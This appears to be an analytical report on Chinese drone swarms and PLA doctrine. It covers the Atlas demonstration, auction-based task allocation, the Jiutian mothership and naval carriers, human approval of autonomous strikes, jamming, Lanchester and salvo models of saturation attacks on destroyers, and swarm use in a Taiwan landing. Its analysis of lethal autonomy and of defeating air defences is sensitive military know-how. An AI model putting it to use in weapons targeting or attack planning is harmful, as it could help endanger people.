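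### What "autonomous strike" leaves unsaid

In the CCTV+ clip, Zhang says that the swarm has "autonomously identified" the command vehicle and that "we will carry out an autonomous strike". Neither phrase shows whether a person had to approve anything.

"Autonomously identified" means at least that software labelled one of the objects as the command vehicle. The system could then have acted on the label or shown it to an operator for confirmation. CCTV did not report how certain the identification was, or whether CETC had trained the software on pictures of the same three targets.

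"Autonomous strike" is even vaguer. It may mean only that the drone steered itself during the final dive, as the drones did in 2020 after a person tapped on the target. It may also mean that an operator approved the mission before launch and the software handled everything afterwards. The operator may or may not have been able to stop the attack. Zhang's "we" suggests that the people in the room were deciding when to proceed, but an engineer might also say "we" when describing an automatic sequence.

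The clip shows an operator at work and a screen with the "designated target", but not who designated it. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* reported that Atlas "allegedly controlled everything on its own", but the footage is equally consistent with a person giving approval off camera.

The disputed order of events affects how an officer could have approved the attack. If Atlas identified the vehicle before the attack drones launched, as CCTV reported, there was a pause in which an officer could look at the image and approve the launch. If the drones were already in the air, as in the EurAsian Times version, an approval would have had to reach them over a radio link that an enemy could jam. PLA writers have their own views on when a person should give that approval, but the Atlas footage doesn't show which of them CETC followed.

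### Dividing the work, with and without a link

Xiang's "autonomous negotiation" could refer to several methods, and CCTV did not say which one NUDT uses. One example is an auction, which many swarm designers use.

Suppose an enemy shoots down a swarm's jamming drone, and three other drones could replace it. Each calculates a bid, in this example the seconds it needs to reach the lost drone's position plus a penalty for abandoning its current task. The drone with the lowest bid takes over the jamming.

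| Drone | Current task | Travel time | Penalty | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tracking the target | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| B | Circling in reserve | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| C | Searching | 50 | 30 | 80 |

Drone B gets the job even though it is the farthest away. The drones broadcast their bids and apply the same rule to the same numbers, so no leader or operator has to announce the result. Engineers or commanders still influence the outcome because they set the penalties beforehand. If they had given tracking a penalty of 20, drone A would have bid 60 and left the target unwatched.

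The auction depends on the drones receiving one another's bids. If drone C misses B's message, its own bid is the lowest it has, so both drones leave their posts. Drone A can prevent this by passing B's bid along to C. Jamming disrupts these exchanges. In June, DroneXL (2026) observed that jamming had been a cheap and reliable defence for years, in its coverage of a Chinese paper on swarms that hunt through jamming. DroneXL dismissed the paper's 100 percent figure, which came from simulation, as "noise", but took the attempt to overcome the weakness seriously.

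How much a swarm loses depends on which links the enemy cuts. Drones that lose contact with the operator but can still reach each other can keep holding auctions and dividing up a search area. Xiang described something similar in January, with drones searching under interference, but did not claim that they would also attack without a link. In the 2023 test, the swarm also restored its links before it guided the munitions to the target. An operator who has lost contact cannot approve a strike or call one off, so a swarm allowed to attack without a link has much more authority than one allowed only to search.

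If the drones cannot reach each other either, they cannot exchange bids. Zhang's solution was "interaction without communication", in which drones would understand their companions' intentions even without a signal. In practice, each drone could carry the same rules and watch its neighbours through a camera. If a neighbour turns towards the vehicle on the left, the drone takes the one on the right. If smoke or a hill hides the neighbour, both drones may pick the same vehicle.

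Zhang, an Atlas engineer, was describing an ambition. In the Chinese account, the word "goal" introduces the passage about working without a signal, and Zhang then talks about *developing* navigation that does not need satellites. The last item on the list is "large-scale full autonomy", in which mixed groups of air, ground and water vehicles need no human control and make the final decisions themselves. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) quotes the lines about zero signal and no human controls as claims about what the drones can already do. Someone who read only the English version would think Atlas already had these abilities.

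### CETC's assessment, September 2026

Zhang's institute at CETC published a fuller account of the technology on 6 September 2026. In it, the institute named five capabilities that a swarm needs in battle and argued that all five must advance together. Liang summarized its verdicts, which look like this in plainer terms:

| Capability | What CETC calls mature or achieved | What CETC calls unfinished |
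|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of similar drones recover from losses, broken links and interference | Mixed groups of air, land and sea vehicles doing the same where an enemy blocks signals |
| Situational awareness | Drones combine their sensor data to screen targets, see through camouflage and fix positions | Recognizing small targets against cluttered backgrounds |
| Planning and decision-making | Large fixed-wing swarms change formation, plan paths and reassign tasks | Inventing tactics and adapting to an opponent |
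| Mission execution | Rapid deployment and a full sequence from scouting to strike and damage assessment | Coordination between air, ground and sea vehicles, and operations with several services |
| Learning and evolution | Swarms improve through trial and error and repeated practice against adversaries | Learning fully on their own during operations |

CETC has an interest in calling its products mature, and the middle column goes well beyond the public evidence. One entry, for instance, is that China has "fully mastered" task allocation in large fixed-wing swarms. This may be true, but we can't tell from the Atlas footage. The right-hand column is more credible because CETC gains less from admitting faults. The gaps listed there are mostly near the top of the ladder, where an opponent reacts and the armed services have to use the system together.

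Two of the gaps also bear on the March demonstration. CETC admits that recognizing targets in clutter is still difficult, and the three targets on the test range were an easy case. CCTV also presented the different sizes of Atlas drone as complementary parts of one force. Six months later, CETC wrote that mixed swarms would "gradually become viable" after breakthroughs in algorithms, coordination and long-range networking. The statements do not strictly conflict, because combining drones of two sizes is easier than combining aircraft with boats, but the March broadcast made the technology seem more finished.

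CETC also criticized its own industry for overlapping projects, redundant development and an "excessive focus on hype over tangible results". It asked for more realistic drills and common standards so that systems could work together. In January DroneXL had contrasted the Pentagon's trouble connecting drones from many manufacturers with NUDT's approach, in which one institution controlled every part. CETC's request for common standards suggests that China faces the same trouble when it tries to connect different institutions' swarms.

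## Swarms launched from aircraft and ships

Small drones cannot fly far, so trucks must carry them fairly close to the enemy before launching them. A mothership, which is an aircraft or ship that carries drones, could take them hundreds of kilometres farther. Chinese firms and shipyards have shown several candidates. There is good public evidence that some of these carriers fly or sail, but much less about what their drones would do after release.

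### The Jiutian in flight and in advertising

The best-known candidate is the Jiutian ("High Sky"), an uncrewed jet from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the country's dominant aircraft maker. AVIC showed it at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024 and first flew it on 11 December 2025, at Pucheng in Shaanxi province. It has a 25-metre wingspan, weighs up to 16 tonnes at take-off and can carry 6 tonnes. That is about three times the take-off weight of the American MQ-9 Reaper, going by the figures in TWZ's *China’s High-Flying Swarm Mothership Drone Has Flown* (2025). (TWZ is short for The War Zone.)

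Engineers used the short first flight to test the overall design and basic flight performance, according to *Large, unmanned jet makes maiden flight* (Zhao, 2025). *China's Jiutian drone swarm-launching UAV conducts first flight* (Kadidal) describes CCTV footage of a take-off, a pass over the airbase with the landing gear down, and a landing. The Aviationist had suggested that the aircraft shown at Zhuhai might be a full-sized mock-up, but the aircraft that flew had the same number, 004, so it was probably the same airframe.

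All the information about the Jiutian's use for swarms comes from AVIC's description and from pictures. AVIC advertises a fuselage bay for more than 100 loitering munitions or small attack drones. Dividing the 6-tonne payload by 100 gives 60 kilograms for each drone and its share of the launch racks. That is six times the weight of the cheapest Atlas drone, so weight alone would not rule out AVIC's number. But a Jiutian with a full bay would not fly the advertised 7,000 kilometres, because that is its ferry range, the distance an aircraft covers with little or no payload.

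The launch module at Zhuhai had the English words "Isomerism Hive Module" on its side. The Aviationist read the first word as "Immersion" and wondered whether the label referred to autonomous swarm software, but AVIC later confirmed that it meant a swarm launcher. Isomerism is a term from chemistry, and the Chinese original probably meant "heterogeneous", with different kinds of drone in one bay. If so, AVIC was advertising a mixed swarm almost two years before CETC wrote that such swarms would "gradually become viable".

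In May 2025, seven months before the Jiutian's first flight, Chinese state television showed an animated attack on American aircraft carriers. As The Aviationist describes it, a group of Jiutians releases hundreds of drones, some resembling quadcopters and others with wings. The drones overwhelm the carriers and their escorts, clearing the way for ballistic and cruise missiles. An animation doesn't show that real drones can cooperate, so the film is evidence of how Chinese broadcasters present the aircraft, but not for any claim on the ladder of claims.

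Defense Update considers it unlikely that the Jiutian would drop quadcopters or other small multirotor drones over contested areas, given its altitude, its speed and its vulnerability to long-range air defences. It considers it realistic for the aircraft to launch a smaller swarm of winged one-way attack drones, which can fly hundreds of kilometres or more. These drones are heavier, and if each weighed 200 kilograms, the Jiutian could lift at most 30, not counting the weight of the racks.

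Releasing drones in flight also raises problems that launching them from a truck does not. The air at 15 kilometres, the Jiutian's maximum operating height, is about a sixth as dense as at sea level, so a small propeller drone would drop a long way before its wings could hold it up. The Jiutian could descend before releasing its drones, but that would put it at more risk. The drones would then have to find one another. If the Jiutian released 100 of them at the same three-second intervals as CETC's truck, they would form a line more than 16 kilometres long with the aircraft flying at its minimum speed of about 200 kilometres an hour, and nearly 60 kilometres long at its cruising speed.

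No public report up to early December 2026 describes a Jiutian releasing a swarm. Civil aviation officials inspected the test centre on 15 April 2026, and Army Recognition's *China Advances Jiutian Drone Mothership for Battlefield Logistics and Swarm Deployment* still attributed the swarm role to concepts from state media. Other Chinese makers publicize similar tests. Global Times' *China's 7-ton-class logistics drone completes airdrop test, advancing intelligent delivery capabilities* (2026) reports that the state company NORINCO first flew a 7-tonne cargo drone in March 2026 and had announced an automatic cargo drop by November. AVIC would have a similar reason to advertise a successful swarm release, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that none has happened, though the PLA could be keeping one secret.

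More information may emerge at the next Zhuhai airshow, which opens on 7 December 2026. Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, expects upgraded versions of two other large combat drones, the CH-7 and CH-9. Uncut film of drones leaving the Jiutian's bay and forming a group would be much more informative than a parked Jiutian with its bay doors open, which would add little to what AVIC showed in 2024.

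Some earlier accounts reported events before they happened. Before the first flight, Defense Update said it was planned for the end of June 2025. Grey Dynamics' *Jiu Tian* reported that the aircraft had flown that month and cited the "test flights in June" as a sign of where the Chinese defence industry was heading.

It is also unclear whether the PLA wants the Jiutian. The Aviationist found little information about PLA interest in it and suggested that AVIC might mainly hope for exports. The official announcements stressed heavy cargo, disaster relief and mapping, although TWZ expects logistics to be at most a secondary role. For now, the aircraft is better evidence of AVIC's sales goals than of how much control PLA commanders would give to software.

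### Why distance makes carriers attractive

A small drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs two hours to reach a warship spotted 300 kilometres away, if its battery or fuel lasts that long. In that time a ship moving at 30 knots can travel about 110 kilometres, so the drones have a large area to search. An aircraft carrying the drones at 700 kilometres an hour, roughly the Jiutian's cruising speed, covers the first 250 kilometres in 21 minutes. The drones cover the last 50 in another 20 minutes, and by then the ship has moved less than 40 kilometres.

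The carrier also helps with communications. Drones' radio links travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their range. As a rule of thumb, the maximum range in kilometres is about 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the heights, in metres, of the two ends of the link. A ten-metre mast on the coast can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from about 54 kilometres away. A relay at 15,000 metres could in principle reach the same drone from about 545 kilometres away, given a strong enough signal and no jamming.

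PLA writers have noticed both advantages. In July 2026 Liu Fan and Liu Han published *无人机母机* in *PLA Daily*, an article about drone motherships in the United States, Turkey, Ukraine and Singapore. They argue that a mothership can stay outside the range of enemy air defences while its cheap drones attack from many directions, and that it can relay signals to drones that would otherwise lose contact. They do not discuss the Jiutian, but the article appeared in the paper's coverage of foreign militaries. In Zhao's report on the Jiutian's first flight, Wang Yanan, the editor of a Chinese aerospace magazine, similarly says that the aircraft could patrol beyond an enemy's air defences and release a swarm to overwhelm them.

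However, the carrier becomes a valuable target. Liu and Liu write that an American MQ-20, a jet drone that has served as a test mothership, costs more than ten million dollars, and that one loaded with dozens of munitions can be worth as much as a light fighter. An enemy who destroys the carrier before it releases its drones also destroys the drones. Making the carrier stealthier would raise its price and leave less space for drones. The Jiutian is large, fairly slow and not stealthy, so against a well-armed opponent it would probably have to release its drones from farther away than in the example above. The drones would then need more range, so they would be bigger and the Jiutian could carry fewer.

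### Who directs the drones after release

Suppose a Jiutian releases forty drones 200 kilometres from a group of warships, and a missile destroys the aircraft ten minutes later. What the drones do next depends on who was directing them.

If a distant operator controlled the drones, the orders probably went through the Jiutian. TWZ points out a dome on its nose consistent with communications beyond the horizon, which usually means a satellite link. Instructions would travel from the operator to a satellite, then to the Jiutian, then to the drones, and an enemy could break the connection at any stage. If the Jiutian were lost, the drones would follow whatever instructions their programmers had written for a lost signal. They might circle until they ran out of power, crash into the sea or continue the attack. The programmers would have made that choice months earlier, without knowing what situation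 the drones would face.

If the carrier's software directs the drones, losing the carrier deprives them of their planner as well as their communications link. This is the usual weakness of centralized control. Still, the Jiutian has room for more computing power and better sensors than a 10-kilogram drone, and its software can compare reports from the whole group. A person could also approve the carrier's plan instead of dealing with forty drones separately.

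If the **group itself** was in charge, losing the mothership matters much less. The drones can keep bidding for tasks among themselves, as in the auction described earlier. But the operator can no longer recall them, because the messages went through the destroyed aircraft. A commander who wants a swarm to survive the loss of its mothership therefore has to either program it to break off its attack or accept that it may keep attacking when nobody can stop it.

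It is unclear from accounts of the Jiutian which arrangement AVIC intends. Grey Dynamics gives descriptions that fit different designs. It calls the aircraft a command node that coordinates the smaller drones in flight, but also writes that it relies on "pre-programmed swarms and untested AI coordination" and that jamming could make the entire swarm fail. Liu and Liu expect motherships in general to become relays and control posts, but they list reliable communication under jamming, real-time task allocation and group-level decisions by AI as problems that remain unsolved worldwide. They also warn that a swarm could slip out of control or hit friendly forces. Other PLA authors would divide control among several layers of drones, with people at the top.

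Liu and Liu call recovering the drones in mid-air the most difficult problem of all. Their example is Gremlins, a DARPA programme that caught one small drone with a C-130 transport aircraft in 2021, after several failures and in near-ideal test conditions. Until someone solves this problem, drones released far out at sea have nowhere to land, and an officer who calls off the attack loses them all. That gives commanders a reason to do their careful checking before release, and perhaps to treat the order to release as the order to attack.

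A useful test would be to switch off the mothership's transmitter halfway through and record what the drones did.

### The L30 boat exercise

The most detailed Chinese example at sea involves boats rather than aircraft. The L30 is a 7.5-metre uncrewed surface vessel with radar, cameras and a top speed of 35 knots. Army Recognition's *China tests first autonomous maritime drone swarm* describes an exercise off Zhuhai in which several L30s patrolled an area, detected a simulated intruder and surrounded it.

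The boats first followed predefined routes to a patrol zone, where each searched its own sector. When the intruder appeared, the group changed position and several boats approached from different directions to block its escape. They could stop to get better sensor readings before closing in together. According to Army Recognition, the operators gave a general command at the start, and the software then assigned roles, adjusted the formation and recalculated routes. People authorized the mission but did not have to control each manoeuvre.

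Army Recognition attributes the exercise to "China" and credits the pictures to CCTV, but does not say whether the navy, the coast guard or a company organized it. The boats' tasks suggest policing, because patrolling, blocking and stopping an intruder are coast guard work, but a manufacturer could stage the same scene for customers. The headline presents the exercise as a way to counter the US Navy, while most of the article is about coastal security. The date is also uncertain. Army Recognition gives 25 March 2026 for both the exercise and the release of the footage, but the Atlas broadcast was on the same day, so that may be only when CCTV showed the film.

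What the exercise shows about the PLA depends on who organized it, and the organizer is not identified. If the navy ran it, the exercise is some evidence that naval officers are willing to let software divide up an interception, whereas a company's exercise would show what the company offers.

Surrounding a moving boat is a better test of task allocation than hitting a parked vehicle, because the boats have to arrive from different directions at about the same time. If an intruder is travelling at 20 knots and two L30s start five nautical miles away, one directly ahead and one directly behind, then at 35 knots the boat ahead meets it in five and a half minutes, while the boat behind needs 20. If both head straight for the intruder, it faces one opponent at a time and can slip past. The software has to delay the front boat, and swap the two boats' roles if the intruder turns around.

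A script could have produced the same encirclement if the engineers knew the intruder's route. Army Recognition does not mention the intruder trying to outwit the boats, or say how many L30s took part. It says the group can tolerate losing a boat, but describes no test in which one dropped out. It also presents one operator supervising several boats as a future possibility. The exercise is therefore reasonable evidence that the boats held formation and probable evidence that software assigned their roles. It is no evidence of how they would perform under jamming, and because there was only one intruder, it did not test whether the software could tell a smuggler from a fishing boat.

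Boats also give a supervisor more time than aircraft do, because an L30 can stop and wait for an answer and a fixed-wing drone cannot. Ramming leaves less time. Army Recognition reports that the concept allows controlled ramming to disable a vessel, and at 35 knots a boat covers the last 500 metres in 28 seconds. If the general command at the start covers ramming, software decides whether two boats collide, but if a person has to approve the ramming separately, the software only positions the boats. The published account supports either reading, since it assigns "engagement decisions" to AI and mission authorization to people.

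### Drone carriers that have not launched a swarm

The research ship Zhu Hai Yun comes closer to a real group launch than any other ship here. It is about 88 metres long, plans its own course and avoids hazards, and remote operators can take over. The Batch's *Autonomous Drone Carrier*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reports that the ship carries aerial, surface and underwater drones and that it released and recovered all of them during its final trials.

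However, there is no figure for the number of drones and no description of them cooperating. The phrase "released and recovered all drones" would also fit a crew that launched and collected a quadcopter, a small boat and an underwater vehicle one at a time. The Batch calls Zhu Hai Yun a naval ship, but the tasks it lists for the first year include mapping, observation and sampling the sea as well as patrols. The ship's own autonomy is a separate matter, because software that steers one ship around obstacles does not have to divide work among many aircraft.

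Several smaller vessels have been called "drone carriers" because of their flat decks. In October 2025 Chinese television showed an AR-500CJ, an uncrewed helicopter, operating from one about 100 metres long, according to TWZ's *Chinese ‘Mini Drone Carrier’ Seen Being Used As Test Ship*. The flights tested one aircraft on a moving deck. AVIC offers the helicopter for surveillance and for relaying signals. Janes' *Special Report* (2026) reports that AVIC was still developing the AR-500CJ that year, along with a newer shipborne model, the AR-600.

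The same shipyard, Jiangsu Dayang Marine, has built at least two twin-hulled drone "motherships". TWZ thinks they are mainly for training and testing, particularly for imitating the drones and electronic interference that Chinese crews might face. Drones flying fixed routes would be enough for a destroyer's crew to practise shooting them down. Film of many drones leaving one of these ships could therefore show the PLA practising its defences against a swarm rather than testing a swarm of its own.

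A cargo ship in Shanghai first appeared in late December 2025 with about 60 missile launch cells in containers. Within days, workers had removed many of the containers, leaving 24 cells, and installed an electromagnetic catapult made of four trucks locked end to end. Rogoway (2026), in *Chinese Cargo Ship Converted To Launch Advanced Combat Drones Emerges*, describes one large combat drone on the catapult and another behind it, but cautions that both may be mock-ups.

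Rogoway reports no launch. The ship has no way to recover its drones, and it is unclear whether the trucks would stay aligned on a rolling deck, where the power would come from or whether a drone would clear the bow. Rogoway suspects that the ship was partly meant to be seen, because unusually sharp close-up photographs reached the internet within a day or so. Even if everything works, the catapult would launch only one large aircraft at a time. The ship could launch a few combat drones from an unexpected place, but whether they then acted as a group would depend on their software, which is not visible in photographs.

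### One drone on the Sichuan

The strongest naval evidence concerns the Sichuan, the first of China's Type 076 amphibious assault ships. It displaces more than 40,000 tonnes and has an electromagnetic catapult and equipment to stop aircraft as they land. On 30 October 2026 Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *China's first shipborne stealth reconnaissance-strike integrated drone completes first takeoff* (2026) that a GJ-21, a stealthy combat drone, had recently taken off from the ship and landed on it for the first time. The report cites a navy source and does not date the flight. Trevithick's *Stealthy GJ-21 Drone Has Launched And Recovered From Type 076* (2026) presents the flight as a Chinese claim, but one consistent with more than a year of visible preparation.

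Landing on a ship is difficult because the deck is short and moves forward while it pitches and rolls, and the drone has to catch a wire with its hook. But the landing software has only one aircraft and one ship to deal with. Swarm software has to detect when a drone has been lost, decide which one should take over its job, and avoid sending two aircraft after the same target. A drone could land reliably before its makers had begun work on any of that. Likewise, the truck-launched drones in the previous section may cooperate quite well even though most of them could not land on a ship.

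Several GJ-21s on one deck would not show whether they operate as a swarm, either. If a catapult launched one a minute, the first of ten would have been flying for nine minutes when the last took off. A separate remote crew could fly each drone, or all ten could follow preprogrammed instructions.

The GJ-11, the land-based aircraft from which the GJ-21 derives, may indicate how the PLA will first use such drones. *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Chinese media showed it making a live-fire strike and flying with crewed J-16 and J-20 fighters. A person in a fighter a few kilometres away can direct an accompanying drone over a shorter link than one through a satellite. The drone may need a good deal of autonomy to fly but very little to choose targets.

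None of these accounts reports the launch of an aerial swarm from a Chinese ship. Launching may not be the main obstacle. According to Liang, CETC has written that swarms can deploy from several kinds of carrier vehicle, and a 48-tube launcher that fits on a light truck would also fit on most ships' decks. A navy that wanted a swarm at sea quickly could start by putting the truck on a ship, without needing a stealth drone or a catapult.

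## How PLA writers expect to fight with swarms

PLA writers have proposed many uses for swarms, from blinding a single radar to blockading an island. Some appear in official texts and others in one engineer's simulation, so they deserve very different weight.

### How much weight a PLA text carries

Defence white papers and *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook for senior officers, carry the most authority. The textbook's 2020 edition called intelligentization a "new military revolution" and urged the development of intelligent uncrewed systems, according to *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. Such texts are good evidence that the PLA wants these weapons, but they are too general to show how a brigade commander would use them.

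*China Military Science*, the journal of the Academy of Military Sciences, and *PLA Daily* rank below them. The Party controls both, so the ideas they publish are at least acceptable to discuss, but the officers who write for them disagree with one another. On 12 March 2026, for example, *PLA Daily* ran a commentary arguing that uncrewed warfare does not necessarily reduce the material costs of war. Five days later it ran an article on how cheap drones could win through numbers. The two positions are compatible, but they would lead a procurement office to buy different things.

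Technical journals and patents are the most specific sources but the weakest evidence of what commanders intend. A simulated blockade shows that an engineer found the problem worth studying. A patent is even weaker evidence, because inventors patent many ideas that no army buys. ISW cites a finding by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, that the first PLA-affiliated patent application for swarm technology dates from 2009, which is evidence of early interest but not of a plan to use swarms.

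An idea deserves more weight when several institutions reach it independently, and still more when an ordinary unit practises it, because a commander has then spent time and money on it. Of the uses below, only a landing on Taiwan has both kinds of support.

### Goose flocks, bee swarms and motherships

PLA researchers have named three swarm tactics. In the "goose flock", drones attack in sequence, some scouting, others jamming and the rest striking. In the "bee swarm", a mass of drones saturates targets that planners have already chosen. In "mothership" warfare, carriers like the Jiutian release drones near the enemy.

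Suppose a goose flock attacks an air-defence battery. Scouts approach until the battery switches on its radar, jammers blind the radar, and attack drones dive on it. People can run a similar sequence without a swarm. According to Ditter, a 2022 article in *PLA Daily* described how Azerbaijan flew converted An-2 transport aircraft as decoys in 2020. When Armenian crews turned on their radars or fired, they exposed their positions to attack.

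The goose flock needs a lot of group-level autonomy if it has to keep working when a step fails. If the battery shoots down the only jammer, attack drones on a fixed timetable will fly towards a working radar. The group has to delay them, find a replacement jammer and restart the sequence, probably faster than an operator could arrange it. But the tactic also has natural pauses in which a person could look at what the scouts found and then order the strike, while software handled everything else.

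A bee swarm needs much less autonomy because planners have already chosen the targets, and each drone can fly to fixed coordinates at a set time. Pei and Shi (2026), of the PLA's National Defense University, write in *多国动作频频，无人作战力量强势崛起* that low-cost drones will be able to break through high-end defences with such saturation attacks.

Coordination still makes a bee swarm more efficient. In a simple example, 40 drones attack 20 parked vehicles, with two drones assigned to each. The defenders shoot down half the drones at random, and every survivor hits its target. If the drones keep their original assignments, about five vehicles escape because both of their attackers were shot down. If the 20 survivors can divide the targets again, they can hit all 20 vehicles. A PLA commander without such software could get a similar result by sending more drones.

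Mothership warfare is a way of delivering drones, so how much autonomy it needs depends on what the drones do after launch. Ditter cites Wu Minwen, a PLA senior colonel and professor at NUDT, who expects larger land, sea and air platforms to carry and launch swarms. A mothership could release a bee swarm against fuel tanks on an airfield, and the drones would need little more than coordinates. Drones sent to find moving warships would have to divide up the search and coordinate their targeting.

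### Drones hidden in advance

PLA writers also discuss planting drones before a battle to ambush the enemy. A drone waiting on the ground uses far less energy than one circling overhead, and an enemy watching the sky may not notice it. But the commander has to guess where the enemy will pass, and the drones have to stay hidden and working until then.

The drones would mostly have to wait in silence, because radio messages could give away their hiding place. A person nearby might wake them when a convoy appeared. A roadside sensor could wake them instead, but then the last human decision might be weeks old, and refugees or ambulances may have started using the road since then.

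An ambush triggered by a sensor needs a lot of autonomy, mainly to recognize targets. Coordinating the drones takes less autonomy, since they are already in place and only need to avoid all diving on the same truck.

A 2021 PLA exercise included something distantly related, though the troops stayed with their drones. Ditter recounts that special forces, described as "frogmen", reached an island before the landing force and launched handheld drones to scout it.

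### Winning by quantity

The *PLA Daily* article of 17 March 2026 argues that armies have driven up costs by pursuing the best possible performance, and that swarms of cheap, mass-produced drones could to some degree replace that approach. It supports this with Lanchester's square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War. McCauley (2026) summarizes the article for the US Army War College in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*.

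Watkins, in *Lanchester's Theory of Warfare*, gives the equations behind it. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of units on each side, and c₁ and c₂ the rates at which a single unit destroys enemy units. Each side then loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are still shooting:

dn₁/dt = −c₂n₂

dn₂/dt = −c₁n₁

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that c₁n₁² − c₂n₂² stays constant during the fight. A side's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its number, and the stronger side wins if both fight to the end. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

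For example, 200 drones of quality 1 have a strength of 1 × 200², or 40,000. A force of 100 drones of quality 3 has a strength of 3 × 100², or 30,000. The larger force wins with 100 drones left. The smaller force would need drones of quality 4 to match it.

The law assumes that units keep firing until something destroys them, but a one-way attack drone is used up in its first attack, whether or not it hits. If each drone in the example gets only one attack, numbers count once, and the smaller, better force comes out ahead, 300 to 200.

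Davis (2025) argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that drones behave like missile salvos, in that they arrive together and defenders can intercept them. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes developed equations for that kind of fight. In a simplified version, the number of hits is the number of accurate attackers minus the number the defenders stop.

Suppose a defence can stop 40 drones before it has to reload. If 30 drones attack, none get through. If 50 attack, 10 get through, and if 100 attack, 60 do. Doubling the attack from 50 to 100 therefore gets six times as many drones through, a larger gain than the square law predicts. But if the same 100 drones come in two waves of 50 and the defenders reload in between, only 20 get through.

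The salvo model therefore supports the claim that quantity can win, but for a different reason. The attacker has to exceed what the defence can handle at one time, and below that point extra drones may be wasted, so it matters a great deal that the drones arrive together. A shared timetable may be enough against fixed targets, but drones that lose time evading defences or searching for a ship have to adjust to one another to arrive together.

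Hughes also argues that a weaker fleet that strikes first can destroy a stronger one before it fires. The side with more drones could likewise lose a truck with all 48 still in their tubes. Davis thinks Lanchester's law still applies when forces concentrate to take an objective after suppressing the enemy's sensors and drones. It would also suit drones that can return to rearm and attack again.

According to McCauley, the *PLA Daily* article says that winning by quantity depends on controlling costs, producing drones in bulk and keeping units supplied. It also acknowledges that morale, command and training affect combat in ways that are hard to measure. Drones avoid some of these limits because they do not tire, but the article still calls for people to make strategic judgements, plan objectives and respond to sudden developments. It therefore supports letting software handle large numbers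 of drones, but offers only weak support for letting software decide the purpose of a battle.

### Eight drones against a destroyer

Chinese writers also cite American research to argue that enough drones can beat expensive defences. Ditter quotes a 2022 article in the *Journal of Ordnance Equipment Engineering* about simulated attacks on a US destroyer with Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence system. The article credits the Naval Postgraduate School with finding that when eight drones attacked, an average of 2.8 got through.

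A study from that school closely matches the description but not the number. Balbuena, Casserly and colleagues (2012), in *UAV Swarm Attack*, ran 500 simulations of eight drones attacking a destroyer. They were students completing a master's project, and they built their model in Microsoft Excel. They also tested better defences:

| Ship's defences | Average hits from eight drones | Cost for 62 destroyers over 12 years |
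|---|---|---|
| Existing defences | 3.82 | – |
| Extra close-range gun mounts | 2.50 | $816 million |
| Extra guns and better jamming | 1.56 | $1,844 million |
| Extra guns, better jamming and decoy launchers | 1.12 | $2,862 million |

None of these averages is 2.8, so it would be wrong to cite that number as the students' main result. The Chinese authors may have taken it from another study or an intermediate result, or copied it from someone else. If the students' project is their source, they understated the danger to an unmodified ship by about one drone.

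*Military.com*'s *U.S. Navy Plans to Fly First Drone Swarm This Summer* (2016) describes a scenario that favours the attackers. Five to ten drones made from hobby parts approach a ship from all sides in good visibility, secretly controlled from a nearby fishing vessel. Some use visual guidance, while others home in on radar, as the Israeli Harpy does. The ship therefore gets little warning. The drones must arrive at the same time, but they don't need software to divide up tasks.

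The jamming result is the most relevant to autonomy. Better jamming cut the average from 2.50 hits per attack to 1.56 by breaking the link to remotely controlled drones. Drones that could attack without an operator would have escaped that kind of jamming, so in this model autonomy would add up to about one hit per attack. A commander who cares most about getting drones through might therefore accept the loss of control.

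The effect of a larger attack is harder to estimate. If the destroyer can always stop about four drones, 16 attackers would score about 12 hits. If it stops roughly half of any group, they would score about eight. The first assumption fits a crew that runs out of time or ammunition, and the second fits one whose weapons miss about half the time. A PLA planner would need to know which assumption is more accurate before choosing how many drones to send.

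Chinese writers also made their evidence sound stronger as they repeated it. A 2019 article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, claimed that the US military had "discovered through a large number of simulation experiments" that Aegis could not deal with swarms. If this refers to the 2012 project, the newspaper presented a student exercise as a US military finding.

Later combat gives some reason to doubt that eight simple drones would do as well today. Warrior Maven's *US Navy Destroyers Undefeated vs Houthi Drones in Red Sea* reports that American destroyers have an unbroken record against drones fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Warrior Maven's *How Did a US Navy Warship Destroy a Houth Fired 14 Drone* reports that a single warship defeated a 14-drone attack, and lists newer defences, including lasers and better jamming equipment. These cases are weaker evidence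 about a PLA attack, which could involve many more drones and missiles arriving at the same time.

### A landing on Taiwan

PLA writers have worked out the use of swarms against Taiwan in more detail than any other scenario. In 2020, NUDT writers divided an island landing into three phases and assigned swarms tasks in each. The table condenses Ditter's account of their scheme. The right-hand column is an estimate of how much the software would have to decide.

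| Phase | Proposed work for swarms | Group-level autonomy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the sea | Watch enemy positions and sea conditions; deliver medicine, food and equipment | Low, as drones can patrol fixed sectors and follow planned routes |
| Landing | Lure radars away from the main force, jam air defences, strike hidden strongpoints, protect the rear of the beachhead | High, because decoys, jammers and attack drones have to adapt to the defenders and to one another |
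| Advancing inland | Clear obstacles, find targets for long-range weapons, escort crewed aircraft, make the most dangerous attacks | Moderate for scouting; high for attacks close to friendly troops |

The NUDT researchers wrote that Chinese research on drone swarms was still at the "theoretical research stage". The following July, CCTV reported that an amphibious brigade of the PLA's 73rd Group Army had used a swarm as the vanguard of an island-landing exercise for the first time. Its footage shows small rotary-wing drones detecting the enemy before troops attack. According to a later article in the Chinese journal *Weapon*, some of the drones jammed the enemy and others made suicide attacks.

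This would be a small goose flock operated by an ordinary unit, which makes it better evidence of PLA interest than any journal article. However, CCTV did not give the number of drones, and although the brigade practised the sequence, neither account establishes whether software or human pilots assigned the jobs.

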